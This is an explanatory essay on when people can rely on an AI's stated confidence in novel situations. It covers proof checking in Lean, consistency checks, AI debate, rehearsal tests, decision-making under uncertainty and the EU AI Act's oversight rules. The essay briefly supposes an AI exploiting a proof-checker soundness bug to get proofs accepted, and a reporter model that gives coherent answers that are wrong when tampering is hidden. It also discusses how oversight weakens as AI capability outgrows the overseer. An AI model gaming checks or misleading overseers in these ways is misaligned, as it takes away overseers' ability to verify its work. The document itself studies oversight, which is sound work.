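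People may have some advantages that accuracy scores don't measure. Two human experts will often make different mistakes, while copies of the same AI tend to make the same ones. But human experts have often shared a false assumption, as 19th-century physicists did about the aether. People also have a longer history of dealing with new situations, but much of it consists of serious errors, and few of them recorded probabilities beforehand.

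Even when an AI is a better judge than a person, it can make sense to defer to its answer without accepting its confidence. Suppose an AI states 80% confidence on a new kind of question but is right 48% of the time, while a human expert states 30% and is right 30% of the time. Anyone who has to choose between their answers should choose the AI's. But suppose they can also do nothing, and acting on a wrong answer does as much harm as acting on a right one does good. Someone who trusted the AI's 80% would act and lose slightly on average, while someone who trusted the expert's 30% would correctly do nothing. Outperforming people is therefore a stronger reason to defer to an AI when a choice is unavoidable than when waiting is possible.

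The comparison with human judgment therefore shows that people can sometimes be justified in deferring to an AI without a calibration record for the new kind of case. It doesn't show that the AI's stated probabilities are right in such cases.

### Does success on earlier first-time problems count?

Every familiar kind of problem was once new, so a good record can include success on new problems. If an AI has done well on many different kinds of problem, each unlike anything it had been tested on before, that is probably the best argument for deferring to it on another new kind, because it answers the objection that the record covers the wrong cases. We trust an experienced doctor with a strange illness partly because the doctor has handled other strange illnesses well.

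The argument for deference depends on how many kinds of problem the AI has handled, so thousands of answers of one kind count only once. By the rule of three, an AI that had handled 60 kinds without a failure could still have a 5% chance of failing on the next. This assumes that the next kind is as different from the earlier ones as they were from each other. If 50 of the 60 were branches of mathematics, the record would be weak evidence of how the AI would handle its first war.

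The argument must also account for failures, which laboratories seldom publicize, and distinguish the quality of a model's answers from the accuracy of its confidence. On the 87 open conjectures, the model solved several problems for the first time but greatly overestimated its chances. Those results gave reason to use its answers once Lean had checked them, but to distrust its forecasts of success. A newer model may do better, but it would need to be tested separately.

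Some philosophers think success alone could never be enough. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that real expertise requires understanding, which AI systems lack, and that a human-AI pair can have expertise and authority only if the person uses the AI well. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that comparing AI with human experts is meant to show only that an AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They add that being a scientific instrument wouldn't necessarily prevent an AI from also being an expert. Understanding matters in practice for deference in new cases because it often lets people apply what they know to problems unlike those they learned from. If an AI could do this reliably across many first-time problems, a user would have a good reason to defer to it, whether or not philosophers called the ability understanding.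 Calling an AI an expert wouldn't make up for lacking that ability.

Even an excellent first-time record would leave out superhuman tasks, because a problem can enter the record only if somebody eventually learns the answer. The reporter that simulates human judgment would do well on every first-time problem that people could check, however new it was. To extend the record to tasks that people can't check, a user would need evidence that the AI's answers don't depend on what people can detect.

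## What can overseers check without relying on the AI's confidence?

An AI's record on checkable questions doesn't establish how well it performs where people can't see its mistakes, so overseers need evidence that doesn't depend on its confidence. They can check the answer, compare it with the AI's answers to related questions, have another AI argue against it, or test the AI on problems that are new to it but have known answers. Each check works in some novel situations but is of little use in others.

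### What does a proof checker establish?

Khaitan and colleagues confirmed their nine solved conjectures using Lean, a programming language in which mathematical proofs are written as code. A small program at its core, the kernel, accepts the code only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. The author's confidence and reputation make no difference, and Lean can confirm results that are too intricate for experts to read. Overseers can trust the kernel, which mathematicians have already run on a great many other proofs, instead of having to trust each author.

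The kernel could contain a mistake. The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, an error that can let a checker accept an invalid proof. An AI trained to get proofs accepted might find it easier to exploit a bug than to prove the theorem. Checking the proof with a second, independently written kernel makes such an exploit much less likely to succeed.

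Authors can also leave gaps in a Lean proof by writing "sorry" in place of a missing step or by adding a new axiom that assumes the difficult part. Both are easy to detect, because Lean can list the axioms that a theorem depends on. The 13 proof files from the conjecture study, about 13,000 lines in total, contain no "sorry" and use only three standard axioms of classical mathematics.

Checking whether the code proves the right thing is harder. Xena's post gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but the statement is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is harmless, since no proof of a false statement should pass. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the statement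 assumes something impossible, Lean will accept a trivial proof of any conclusion.

Anyone who knows Lean would spot the Fermat error at once, but some statements are far longer. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of a certain kind of symmetry. According to Xena, the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, which no one is known to have checked carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof went through, since an error in the definition of one group would probably have made the list wrong and the theorem unprovable.

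Sometimes the code proves something other than the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of those cases (13%), the code does not state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Xena's post gives no reason to think that the papers are wrong. But a reader who relied on the words "checked in Lean" would have wrongly assumed that the main theorem had been checked in all 290 cases.

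### Was it the theorem that OpenAI announced?

The review of another OpenAI proof shows how much work this question can take. The proof was meant to establish that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), a committee of five experts, report on their review in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. In early November they were checking that the definitions and statements in the Lean proof matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and that the formal version agreed with the informal one.

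They found that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Checking the proof in Lean could not reveal this, because the theorem was true and the proof was valid. The committee wrote its own stronger tests, and the submission passed them. OpenAI's claim held up, but the computer check alone would not have shown that.

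The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on. A proof checker can't detect this either, or determine whether a result is new. Khaitan and colleagues acknowledge that ruling out rediscovery in their study would take systematic literature searches, but they describe no such searches.

The committee could write stronger tests because physicists already had a good idea of what Yang–Mills theory should be like. If an AI introduced a new concept and proved theorems about it, experts would have no standard definition to compare with the AI's. Overseers can therefore rely on formal proof more easily when an AI answers a known question than when it answers one that nobody had asked before.

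### What did the proofs assume?

A theorem checked in Lean can also depend on assumptions that Lean has not checked. Mathlib, the shared library of definitions and proved results that Lean users build on, lacks much of what geometric analysis needs. When a conjecture required a fact missing from Mathlib, Khaitan and colleagues added it to the theorem as an explicit hypothesis. For example, the proof about magnetic Cheeger constants, which measure how hard it is to cut a space apart in the presence of a magnetic field, assumes a compactness lemma and some classical inequalities. Lean checked only that the conclusion follows from these assumptions.

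According to the appendix, eight of the nine successes depend on at least one such hypothesis, and the ninth builds standard formulas into its definitions. Most of the assumed facts are well established, so this is a modest weakness. But passing Lean establishes less than it seems to, and a reader has to look at each file to see what was assumed.

Of the 11 files for conjectures that were still open when the model stated its confidence, only two needed no geometric hypotheses. Oddly, those were also the only two whose questions were misworded. In one, the written version of the conjecture left out a condition that the original required, and the model's counterexample violates that condition.

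To catch mismatches, Khaitan and colleagues had one AI model translate each Lean statement back into English and another compare the result with the written conjecture. On an earlier draft, this exposed two errors, one of which would have made a hypothesis impossible to satisfy. In the end, the models judged all 13 pairs faithful, including the two misworded ones, because the comparison could not catch mistakes that were already in the written version. The method also reintroduces some reliance on AI judgment, although comparing two statements is much easier than solving an open problem.

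### Does it matter if nobody understands the proof?

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that machine-checked proofs miss the point, extending an argument they first made with Alan Perlis in 1979. They think mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticizing, generalizing and using it. They fault automated proof on specification, regress and utility, and call OpenAI's release "industrial pollution" that uses up limited human attention.

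The point about specification is right, as the Yang–Mills review and the 38 incomplete formalizations show. Expert attention is also limited. If an expert needed one day to check each formal statement, OpenAI's 290 would take more than a working year. The regress, in which every checker needs another checker, seems less serious, because a small kernel that people have tested for years is easier to trust than a new proof of several hundred pages, even if neither is certain. An overseer often just needs to know whether a claim is true, and an unread proof of the right statement is enough for that, though not for building on the proof's ideas.

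Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI system can change a written proof's argument when turning it into Lean code, so Lean's approval doesn't show that the written proof is correct. In their view, OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written one. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in the worst case, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve in general.

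If the formal statement of the Navier–Stokes theorem is correct and Lean accepts a proof of it, the theorem is true even if the written version has flaws. The objection still matters to people who learn the argument from the written version, or who reuse one of its intermediate steps believing that Lean has checked it.

Checking can also take a lot of computing power. Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was 13 million lines long and asked a mathematician to look at it, but his computer ran out of memory. He could compile the proof only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. An independent overseer would have to find such a machine elsewhere.

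Overseers can use formal proof to check frontier mathematics, including results of superhuman difficulty, and software with a precise specification. Formal proof can't help much in checking predictions about a first war between two countries, because nobody can write down axioms that determine what governments will do.

### Some answers are easy to confirm

Many answers outside formal mathematics are also much easier to check than to find. One by-product of the conjecture study was a counterexample to the claim that a certain weighted surface area is always below 2 for convex shapes, in any number of dimensions. For a cube in d dimensions with sides of length 2a, the weighted area is

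2d × e^(−a²/4) × erf(a/2)^(d−1)

where erf is the error function, which many spreadsheets include. With d = 9 and a = 2.4, this is 18 × 0.237 × 0.472, or about 2.01. A mathematician can derive the formula in a few lines, and anyone can do the arithmetic. The model's confidence then no longer matters.

A puzzle from cryptography had a similarly convenient answer. A US standard adopted in 2000 includes several elliptic curves, which websites and phones use to sign and protect data. Each curve comes from a "seed", an arbitrary-looking string of 20 bytes. The National Security Agency (NSA) never explained where its seeds came from, and some people suspected a hidden weakness. The usual story, which Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) retells, was that an NSA employee had made them from a joke about himself and a colleague. Claude found that they came from an ordinary random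 number generator that started from the clock time.

In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) confirmed this by writing his own version of the procedure. Anyone can start the generator at 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997, follow the published steps and arrive at the seed of P-256, one of the standard curves. All five of the main curves match in this way. Even one match could hardly be a coincidence. There are about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and each published seed appears within the first 10,000 candidates for its starting time. That gives about 6 × 10¹¹ possible seeds out of 2¹⁶⁰ strings of 20 bytes, so the chance that an unrelated seed would be among them is about 4 in 10³⁷.

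The procedure produced 21 valid seeds at the six starting times, but the standards include only 10 of them. Valsorda could not work out why the other 11 were left out. He calculates that even if the NSA had chosen freely among the starting times and the first few candidates, it would have had about 30 bits of freedom, compared with the 70 bits that a known method of planting a weakness could have used. That rules out this method. Other weaknesses could still exist, although 25 years of attempts to find one have failed.

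### Others take a laboratory

In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had searched DNA data and found a set of enzymes that occurs alongside an array of repeated sequences. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that modern gene editing is based on. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reported that nobody yet knew what the system does, and this was still true in early October.

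The announcement combines claims that need different kinds of checks. Other biologists can confirm that the repeats exist and lie next to the enzyme genes by looking at the same sequences, much as Valsorda confirmed the seeds. The system's importance depends on what it does, which only experiments can show. CRISPR was first noticed as an odd repeat in bacterial DNA, but many odd repeats turn out to be unimportant. A model's confidence that this one will prove important would be a forecast about frontier research, and such forecasts are difficult.

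Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reports a dispute over who made the discovery first. A biologist who had worked in Copenhagen said the finding was essentially the same as unpublished work by a team there. If so, the discovery was less new than it seemed. There would be better evidence that the pattern exists, because two groups had noticed it, but their agreement would not show what the pattern does.

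An overseer can often split an AI's answer into parts, accept those that a search or calculation confirms, and treat the rest as hypotheses. Splitting doesn't help when every important part needs an experiment that takes years, or when people must act on the AI's advice before they can see the result.

### Do the AI's answers fit together?

If nobody can check an answer, an overseer can still ask related questions and see whether the answers contradict each other. This differs from output consistency, which is about repeating the same question. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed the method for superhuman systems in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They tried it in three fields where correct answers are hard to come by, and found contradictions in all of them:

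- A chess engine gave opposite evaluations of positions that were equivalent under the rules.
- GPT-4 forecast that a sports record would get better and then worse over time, which a record can't do.
- A model acting as a judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers had added a serious crime to the defendant's record.

A person can tell that a chess engine has made a mistake if it favors different sides in two equivalent positions, even if the engine is the better player. This test requires only a rule that any correct set of answers must obey, and there are many such rules for probabilities. Suppose two models forecast a first war between two countries, with these made-up results.

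| Event | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| War by 2030 | 6% | 6% |
| War by 2035 | 4% | 8% |
| No war by 2035 | 90% | 92% |

Model A's probabilities are inconsistent in two ways. It gives a lower probability to war starting by 2035 than by 2030, even though any war that starts by 2030 has also started by 2035. Its probabilities for war and no war by 2035 also add up to 94% instead of 100%. An overseer can therefore tell that some of these probabilities are wrong years before the outcome is known.

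The overseer doesn't know which figures are wrong, or by how much. Changing Model A's first two figures to 5% each would lower the sum of their squared errors whatever happens, so the original pair is certainly worse. But if no war breaks out, the sum falls only from 0.0052 to 0.0050. Models usually give unprecedented events low probabilities, and contradictions between low probabilities can prove only small errors. The test can't show whether there is a serious error as well.

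Model B passes, but its forecast could still be far off. If the true chance of war by 2035 were 0.5%, the forecast would be 16 times too high. Any set of probabilities that obeys the rules will pass, even one made without any knowledge of the two countries. In the diamond example, a reporter that simulates human judgment could state 95% for "the diamond is safe" and 5% for "the diamond is gone". Those probabilities would be coherent but wrong when the tampering is hidden.

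Consistency may still be a useful hint about accuracy. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measured contradictions by how much money a trader could make from them. If a model gives each of two opposing candidates a 60% chance of winning, the trader can sell it a ticket on each for 60 cents, pay out a dollar on the winner's ticket, and keep 20 cents. Models with fewer exploitable contradictions tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known.

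That correlation is encouraging because consistency scores are available immediately. But it comes from comparing whole forecasting systems on ordinary questions, and a more capable model will probably be both more consistent and more accurate. The correlation is much weaker evidence that one model's consistent answers are more accurate than its inconsistent ones. It could also fade if developers trained models to be consistent, since a model can remove its contradictions without becoming more accurate.

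Consistency tests apply to more situations than any other check here, including unprecedented events, unsolved problems and superhuman tasks. They work wherever people can state a rule that links the answers. But they can show with certainty only that at least one answer is wrong, because answers can be consistent and still be false.

### Can a weaker judge pick the right side of a debate?

People can sometimes follow an argument for an answer they could never have found themselves. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

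Suppose an AI supports its answer with an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. A judge who has time to examine 10 steps, chosen at random, has a 1% chance of finding the error. If an opponent who knows where the error is points to it, the judge needs to examine only that step. Even if the opponent can only identify which half of the argument contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on, 10 rounds are enough to narrow 1,000 steps down to one. Decomposition, which breaks a hard question into parts that people can judge, relies on the same idea.

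Debate depends on the opponent being able to find the error. *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes arguments so long and tangled that neither side can locate the flaw, even though the opponent has good reason to think there is one. If each of 1,000 steps independently has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, there is a 63% chance that at least one is. Yet the opponent can't honestly call any particular step doubtful, and a judge who looks at the steps one by one will find each convincing. Such arguments seem especially likely on tasks beyond human ability.

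Early experiments gave some evidence that people can get good results from systems they can't fully trust. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) had people answer hard questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. They did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did without it. The experiment had no opposing side, so it tested assistance rather than debate.

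*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested whether debate helps a judge find the correct answer. Two copies of a model read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw only their arguments and the quotations in them. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88%, and that of weaker models acting as judges from 48% to 76%. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate.

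These judges were at a disadvantage mainly because they lacked the text. An overseer of frontier research may have all the evidence and still be unable to follow the reasoning. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared the two situations, again with weaker models as judges. When only the debaters had the text, debate beat having the judge answer alone. On mathematics, coding and other tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, the results were mixed. But debate consistently beat consultation, in which a single AI argued for a randomly assigned answer.

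Oversight gets harder as the gap in ability widens. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system rated 400 points above the overseer on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players and chatbots. A player with that lead should win about 10 games out of 11. The estimated success rate was 52% in a debate game and 10% in a game about spotting hidden flaws in code, and both rates fell as the gap grew. These are projections from simple games with models that are now old, so the exact figures mean little for current systems. The difference between the games is more informative, because it suggests that the success of oversight depends heavily on the form of the contest.

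In novel situations, a debate has one clear advantage over stated confidence, which is that it can bring out specific evidence the judge can check, such as a quotation or a faulty step. When the judge can't check any of the evidence, the verdict depends on which side sounds better. Researchers can measure how often judges were right in past debates, but applying that figure to a new kind of question again requires assuming that it carries over.

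### Can overseers rehearse novelty?

Testers can imitate a novel situation by withholding known cases from the AI. The cyclone experiment did this by removing strong storms from the training data. Because testers already have the correct answers for the withheld cases, they can check both the AI's answers and its confidence.

One version withholds a whole domain, such as all the images from one hospital. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, trained or adjusted models to be calibrated in each of several training domains separately, and this improved their performance on domains they had never seen. But such gains can be fragile. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared many methods designed for unseen domains on seven sets of images. When all the methods were tuned equally carefully, none beat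 ordinary training by more than about one percentage point on average. They also stress that researchers must choose their settings without looking at the withheld domain, because otherwise it is no longer new and the test will overstate performance.

Another version withholds all data from after a certain date. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, gives each prediction a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how well the prediction will match the real structure on a standard measure. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a test on 10,795 protein chains whose structures became public after AlphaFold's training data ended. Where AlphaFold's confidence was 80, the measured score averaged about 79, and the correlation between the two was 0.76. This is among the best examples of confidence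 that stayed reliable on new cases. But the new proteins obeyed the same physics as the old ones, and all of them had structures that laboratories could determine.

Protein researchers also register predictions before the outcome is known. In CASP, a regular contest held since 1994, teams predict protein structures that laboratories have determined, or soon will, but have not published. Because teams submit their predictions before seeing the answers, they cannot adjust their methods to fit the answers or quietly drop their failures. When AlphaFold won by a wide margin in 2020, biologists accepted the result quickly, largely because of this procedure.

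Language models make it possible to do something similar with past research. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could tell a study's real summary from one with an altered result. The models picked the real one 81% of the time, compared with 63% for human experts, and were right more often when they were more confident. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to predict the effects found in 70 survey experiments. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects. The correlation was 0.90 for the unpublished experiments, whose results the model could not simply have remembered.

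Testing on past events is less reliable when the model can search the internet. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that later information can leak into such tests in many ways, even when the search covers only pages from before the event. A leak makes a model look more accurate and better calibrated than it would be on a question whose answer isn't yet known.

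Overseers can approximate frontier research by testing an AI on problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model correctly solved six or seven of the ten problems in the second First Proof batch. With so few problems, the 95% intervals for those two scores together run from 31% to 89%, so the test gives little information about the model's true success rate and almost none about its calibration. The problems are also probably easier than open conjectures, because people have already solved them.

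A rehearsal is most informative when it withholds whatever will be missing in the real case. For a new disease, testers could withhold every disease of a similar type. A first war between nuclear powers is much harder to imitate. Testers could take a model whose knowledge ends before some unprecedented past event and describe the situation leading up to it, but there are few such events, and people mostly remember the ones that happened rather than the ones that could have happened but didn't. For superhuman tasks, testers can run a rehearsal only by using overseers who are weaker than the people who know the answers.

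Rehearsals also lose value when later models train on the published answers. Even an unpublished set loses some value each time developers use the results to improve a model, so overseers need a steady supply of new rehearsals.

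## How should people decide when a stated probability may not hold?

Some decisions must be made before anyone can check the AI's prediction. Suppose a farming cooperative must choose this week whether to sow a newly engineered wheat. An AI with a good record on ordinary crops gives a 95% chance that the new wheat will do better than the old one, but nobody has tested the AI on a crop like this. Sowing the new wheat everywhere would earn the cooperative $100,000 more than sowing the old one if the new wheat does better, and $200,000 less if it doesn't. If the new wheat has a probability p of doing better, the average gain in thousands of dollars is 100p − 200(1 − p), which is positive if p is above two-thirds.

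### Discounting the stated figure

The simplest way to allow for doubt is to consider two possibilities. Either the AI's calibration transfers to the new wheat, so that 95% means 95%, or it doesn't, and the AI is right at some other rate. If there is a 60% chance that calibration transfers, and the AI would be right half the time otherwise, the usable figure is

0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%

That is still above two-thirds, so the cooperative should sow. But neither the 60% nor the 50% comes from the AI's record, and other values could change the decision.

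| Chance that calibration transfers | Usable figure if otherwise right 50% of the time | Usable figure if otherwise right 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90.5% | 87.5% |
| 60% | 77% | 65% |
| 30% | 63.5% | 42.5% |

Three of these six figures favor sowing. A 50% estimate can be too high even for a yes-or-no question, because an AI that repeats a common mistake can be wrong much more than half the time. For questions with many possible answers, 50% may be far too high. On the 87 open conjectures, the model gave an average probability of 62% and succeeded 10% of the time.

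Rehearsals could provide some evidence for the 60%. Suppose testers withheld ten kinds of crop in turn and found that the AI's calibration held for six. The 95% interval for the underlying rate would be 31% to 83%, which would put the usable figure between 64% and 87% (still assuming 50% when calibration doesn't hold). Two-thirds is inside the second range, so even this fairly ambitious test would not settle the matter.

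Under the original assumptions, higher stated confidence would hardly help. A stated confidence of 99% would give a usable figure of 79.4%, and even 100% would give only 80%. Someone who needs a 90% chance of success before acting would therefore need better evidence that calibration transfers or an independent check of the answer.

### When the stated risk is tiny

The same reasoning has more dramatic effects when an AI or a human expert calls a disaster almost impossible. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk estimate really gives the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. The overall probability is

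P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where X means that the disaster happens and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a billion, but the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk would be one in a thousand if it were. The first term is about one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

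If the report had put the probability at one in a trillion, the total probability would still be about one in a million. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a more extreme case. A physicist who had studied whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the reasoning is much larger than that, so the figure mostly describes the argument rather than the actual risk.

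One in a thousand seems a reasonable guess for the chance that the argument behind a stated probability has a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also describe a safety analysis for an earlier US collider, which put the chance of one kind of disaster at less than two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance that it was flawed. Two researchers did find a gap, after the collider had been running for five years. The Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, because nobody would have been alive to observe it if such a disaster had destroyed the Earth. The researchers fixed the gap and still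 found the risk to be tiny, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't necessarily mean there is any danger.

The risk that remains if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. If that risk were also one in a billion, the total would stay at one in a billion, so the thousandfold increase depends entirely on an assumption that often has little support. Ord and colleagues admit that there is little basis for choosing this number for the Large Hadron Collider, but they put the burden of proof on those who want to take the risk. They suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the total risk would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one in 10,000 such safety arguments were flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they thought nobody had shown that it was.

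The collider has since run for years without disaster, but that is almost no evidence about who was right, because both sides expected it.

Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid every action that can't be proven safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but with no plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster, so the two risks cancel. This answers the pencil case, but people still have to judge which mechanisms are plausible, and in a novel situation they may not have thought of the right one.

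A second, independent argument helps a great deal. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, both will be flawed only one time in a million, and the total risk in the example falls to about two in a billion. But two arguments from copies of the same AI may well share a flaw.

### What if even the discount is unknown?

If the cooperative can't say where between 64% and 87% the chance of success lies, it could compare how each option does across the whole range. Suppose it can also sow the new wheat on a fifth of its land, and quickly resow that land with the old wheat if the seedlings do badly. This trial would gain $20,000 if the new wheat succeeds and lose $10,000 if it fails. The table shows average gains in thousands of dollars.

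| Option | If the chance of success is 64% | If it is 77% | If it is 87% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sow everywhere | −8 | 31 | 61 |
| Sow a fifth as a trial | 9 | 13 | 16 |
| Keep the old wheat | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One rule is to prefer an option only if it does at least as well as the alternative under every probability in the range. *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, a paper on decision theory, calls such a choice "objectively rational". By this rule, the trial is better than keeping the old wheat. But the rule can't rank the trial against sowing everywhere, because the trial is better at 64% and worse at 87%.

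A second rule, which always gives an answer, is to find each option's lowest average result across all the probabilities in the range, then choose the option with the highest of these. *Maxmin expected utility* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) sets out the theory. The lowest averages here are −8, 9 and 0, so the rule selects the trial. This is less pessimistic than assuming the worst outcome, because someone who assumed that the new wheat would certainly fail would reject the trial too.

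The main objection is that the rule can still be too cautious, because the decision depends on the most pessimistic estimate that anyone takes seriously. If no trial were possible, the rule would select the old wheat because sowing everywhere loses $8,000 on average at the bottom of the range, despite gains of $31,000 and $61,000 further up. If the range started at 67% instead of 64%, the rule would select sowing everywhere. If someone argued that the chance of success might be as low as 30%, the rule would reject even the trial, whether the top of the range was 31% or 99%.

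A compromise is to take a weighted average of the best and worst results for each option. With equal weights, sowing everywhere scores 26.5 and the trial about 12.7, so the cooperative would sow everywhere. But someone has to choose the weights, and they may have as little evidence for that choice as for the original discount.

The worst-case rule sometimes favors acting. If a disease were about to cost growers of the old wheat $50,000, sowing everywhere would be better than keeping the old wheat, even at 64%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how society handles extreme risks, argues that people have to work with rough and disputed probabilities when doing nothing is just one of the options. Choosing to wait also depends on such probabilities, even if nobody writes them down.

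### Making the decision depend less on the probability

People can often change their options instead of refining the estimate. The wheat trial is worthwhile if the chance of success is above one-third, while sowing everywhere requires two-thirds. An overseer who can say only that the chance is "probably better than even" knows enough to run the trial but not to sow everywhere. The trial's threshold is lower because being able to resow limits the loss.

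A safety margin works in a similar way. If an AI calculates that a bridge can carry 40 tonnes, engineers can limit loads to 20 tonnes, and the bridge will hold even if its true capacity is only slightly more than half the AI's figure. This is usually better than requiring the AI to be more confident. In the wheat example, raising the required confidence from 95% to 99% adds only 2.4 points to the usable figure.

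Margins have to be wide enough for errors that nobody has thought of. Ord and colleagues describe Castle Bravo, a 1954 US nuclear test that its designers expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, killing one of its crew. To cover the error, the designers would have had to plan for almost twice their highest estimate.

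### When can use widen gradually?

Trials can also provide the evidence that was missing at the start. An organization might first record an AI's advice without acting on it, then use the advice in a few low-stakes cases, and expand only if the results are good. By the rule of three, after n cases without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 3/n, so a next stage ten times as large could have about 30 failures. This holds for any n, so an organization that can't bear about 30 failures should expand less than tenfold at a time.

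The calculation assumes that the next stage contains the same kinds of cases. Gradual use therefore works best when each stage already includes some of the cases that will be common in the next one. Going from 100 routine insurance claims to 1,000 routine ones is a much smaller step than going to 100 disputed ones.

Gradual widening fails when the first serious error can't be undone. Suppose an AI that controls a chemical plant makes a catastrophic mistake once in 10,000 uses. A trial of 300 uses would have only a 3% chance of revealing the problem, and a million uses would produce about 100 catastrophes. A much longer trial would probably reveal it, but only by causing a catastrophe. Minor accidents may give some warning if they have causes related to those of major ones. Because minor accidents are more common, Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether a risk estimate also predicts the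 right number of them.

Harm can also appear too late to inform the next stage. If a treatment causes cancer after ten years, a one-year trial won't reveal it, and doctors may have given it to millions of people by the time the first cases appear. On superhuman tasks, people may never notice the errors, so each stage will seem to succeed and justify the next one.

### What do the law and AI companies require?

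The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in education, asylum decisions and criminal justice. Under *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, override or ignore its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

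These requirements are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the high-risk rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 to systems built into products. Before the delay became law, Soares (2026) warned in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that some sensitive systems could escape the rules permanently, because the Act does not apply retroactively.

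Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the company providing the system must enable this awareness, although the bias occurs in the organization that uses the system and depends partly on how that organization works. They also expect this duty to be hard to enforce, because a court would often need to know the right decision to establish that an overseer relied too much on an AI, and for many decisions nobody can determine that. This will usually be a problem in novel situations. Article 14 of the Act also doesn't say how an overseer should treat a stated probability for a kind of case that the system's tests did not cover.

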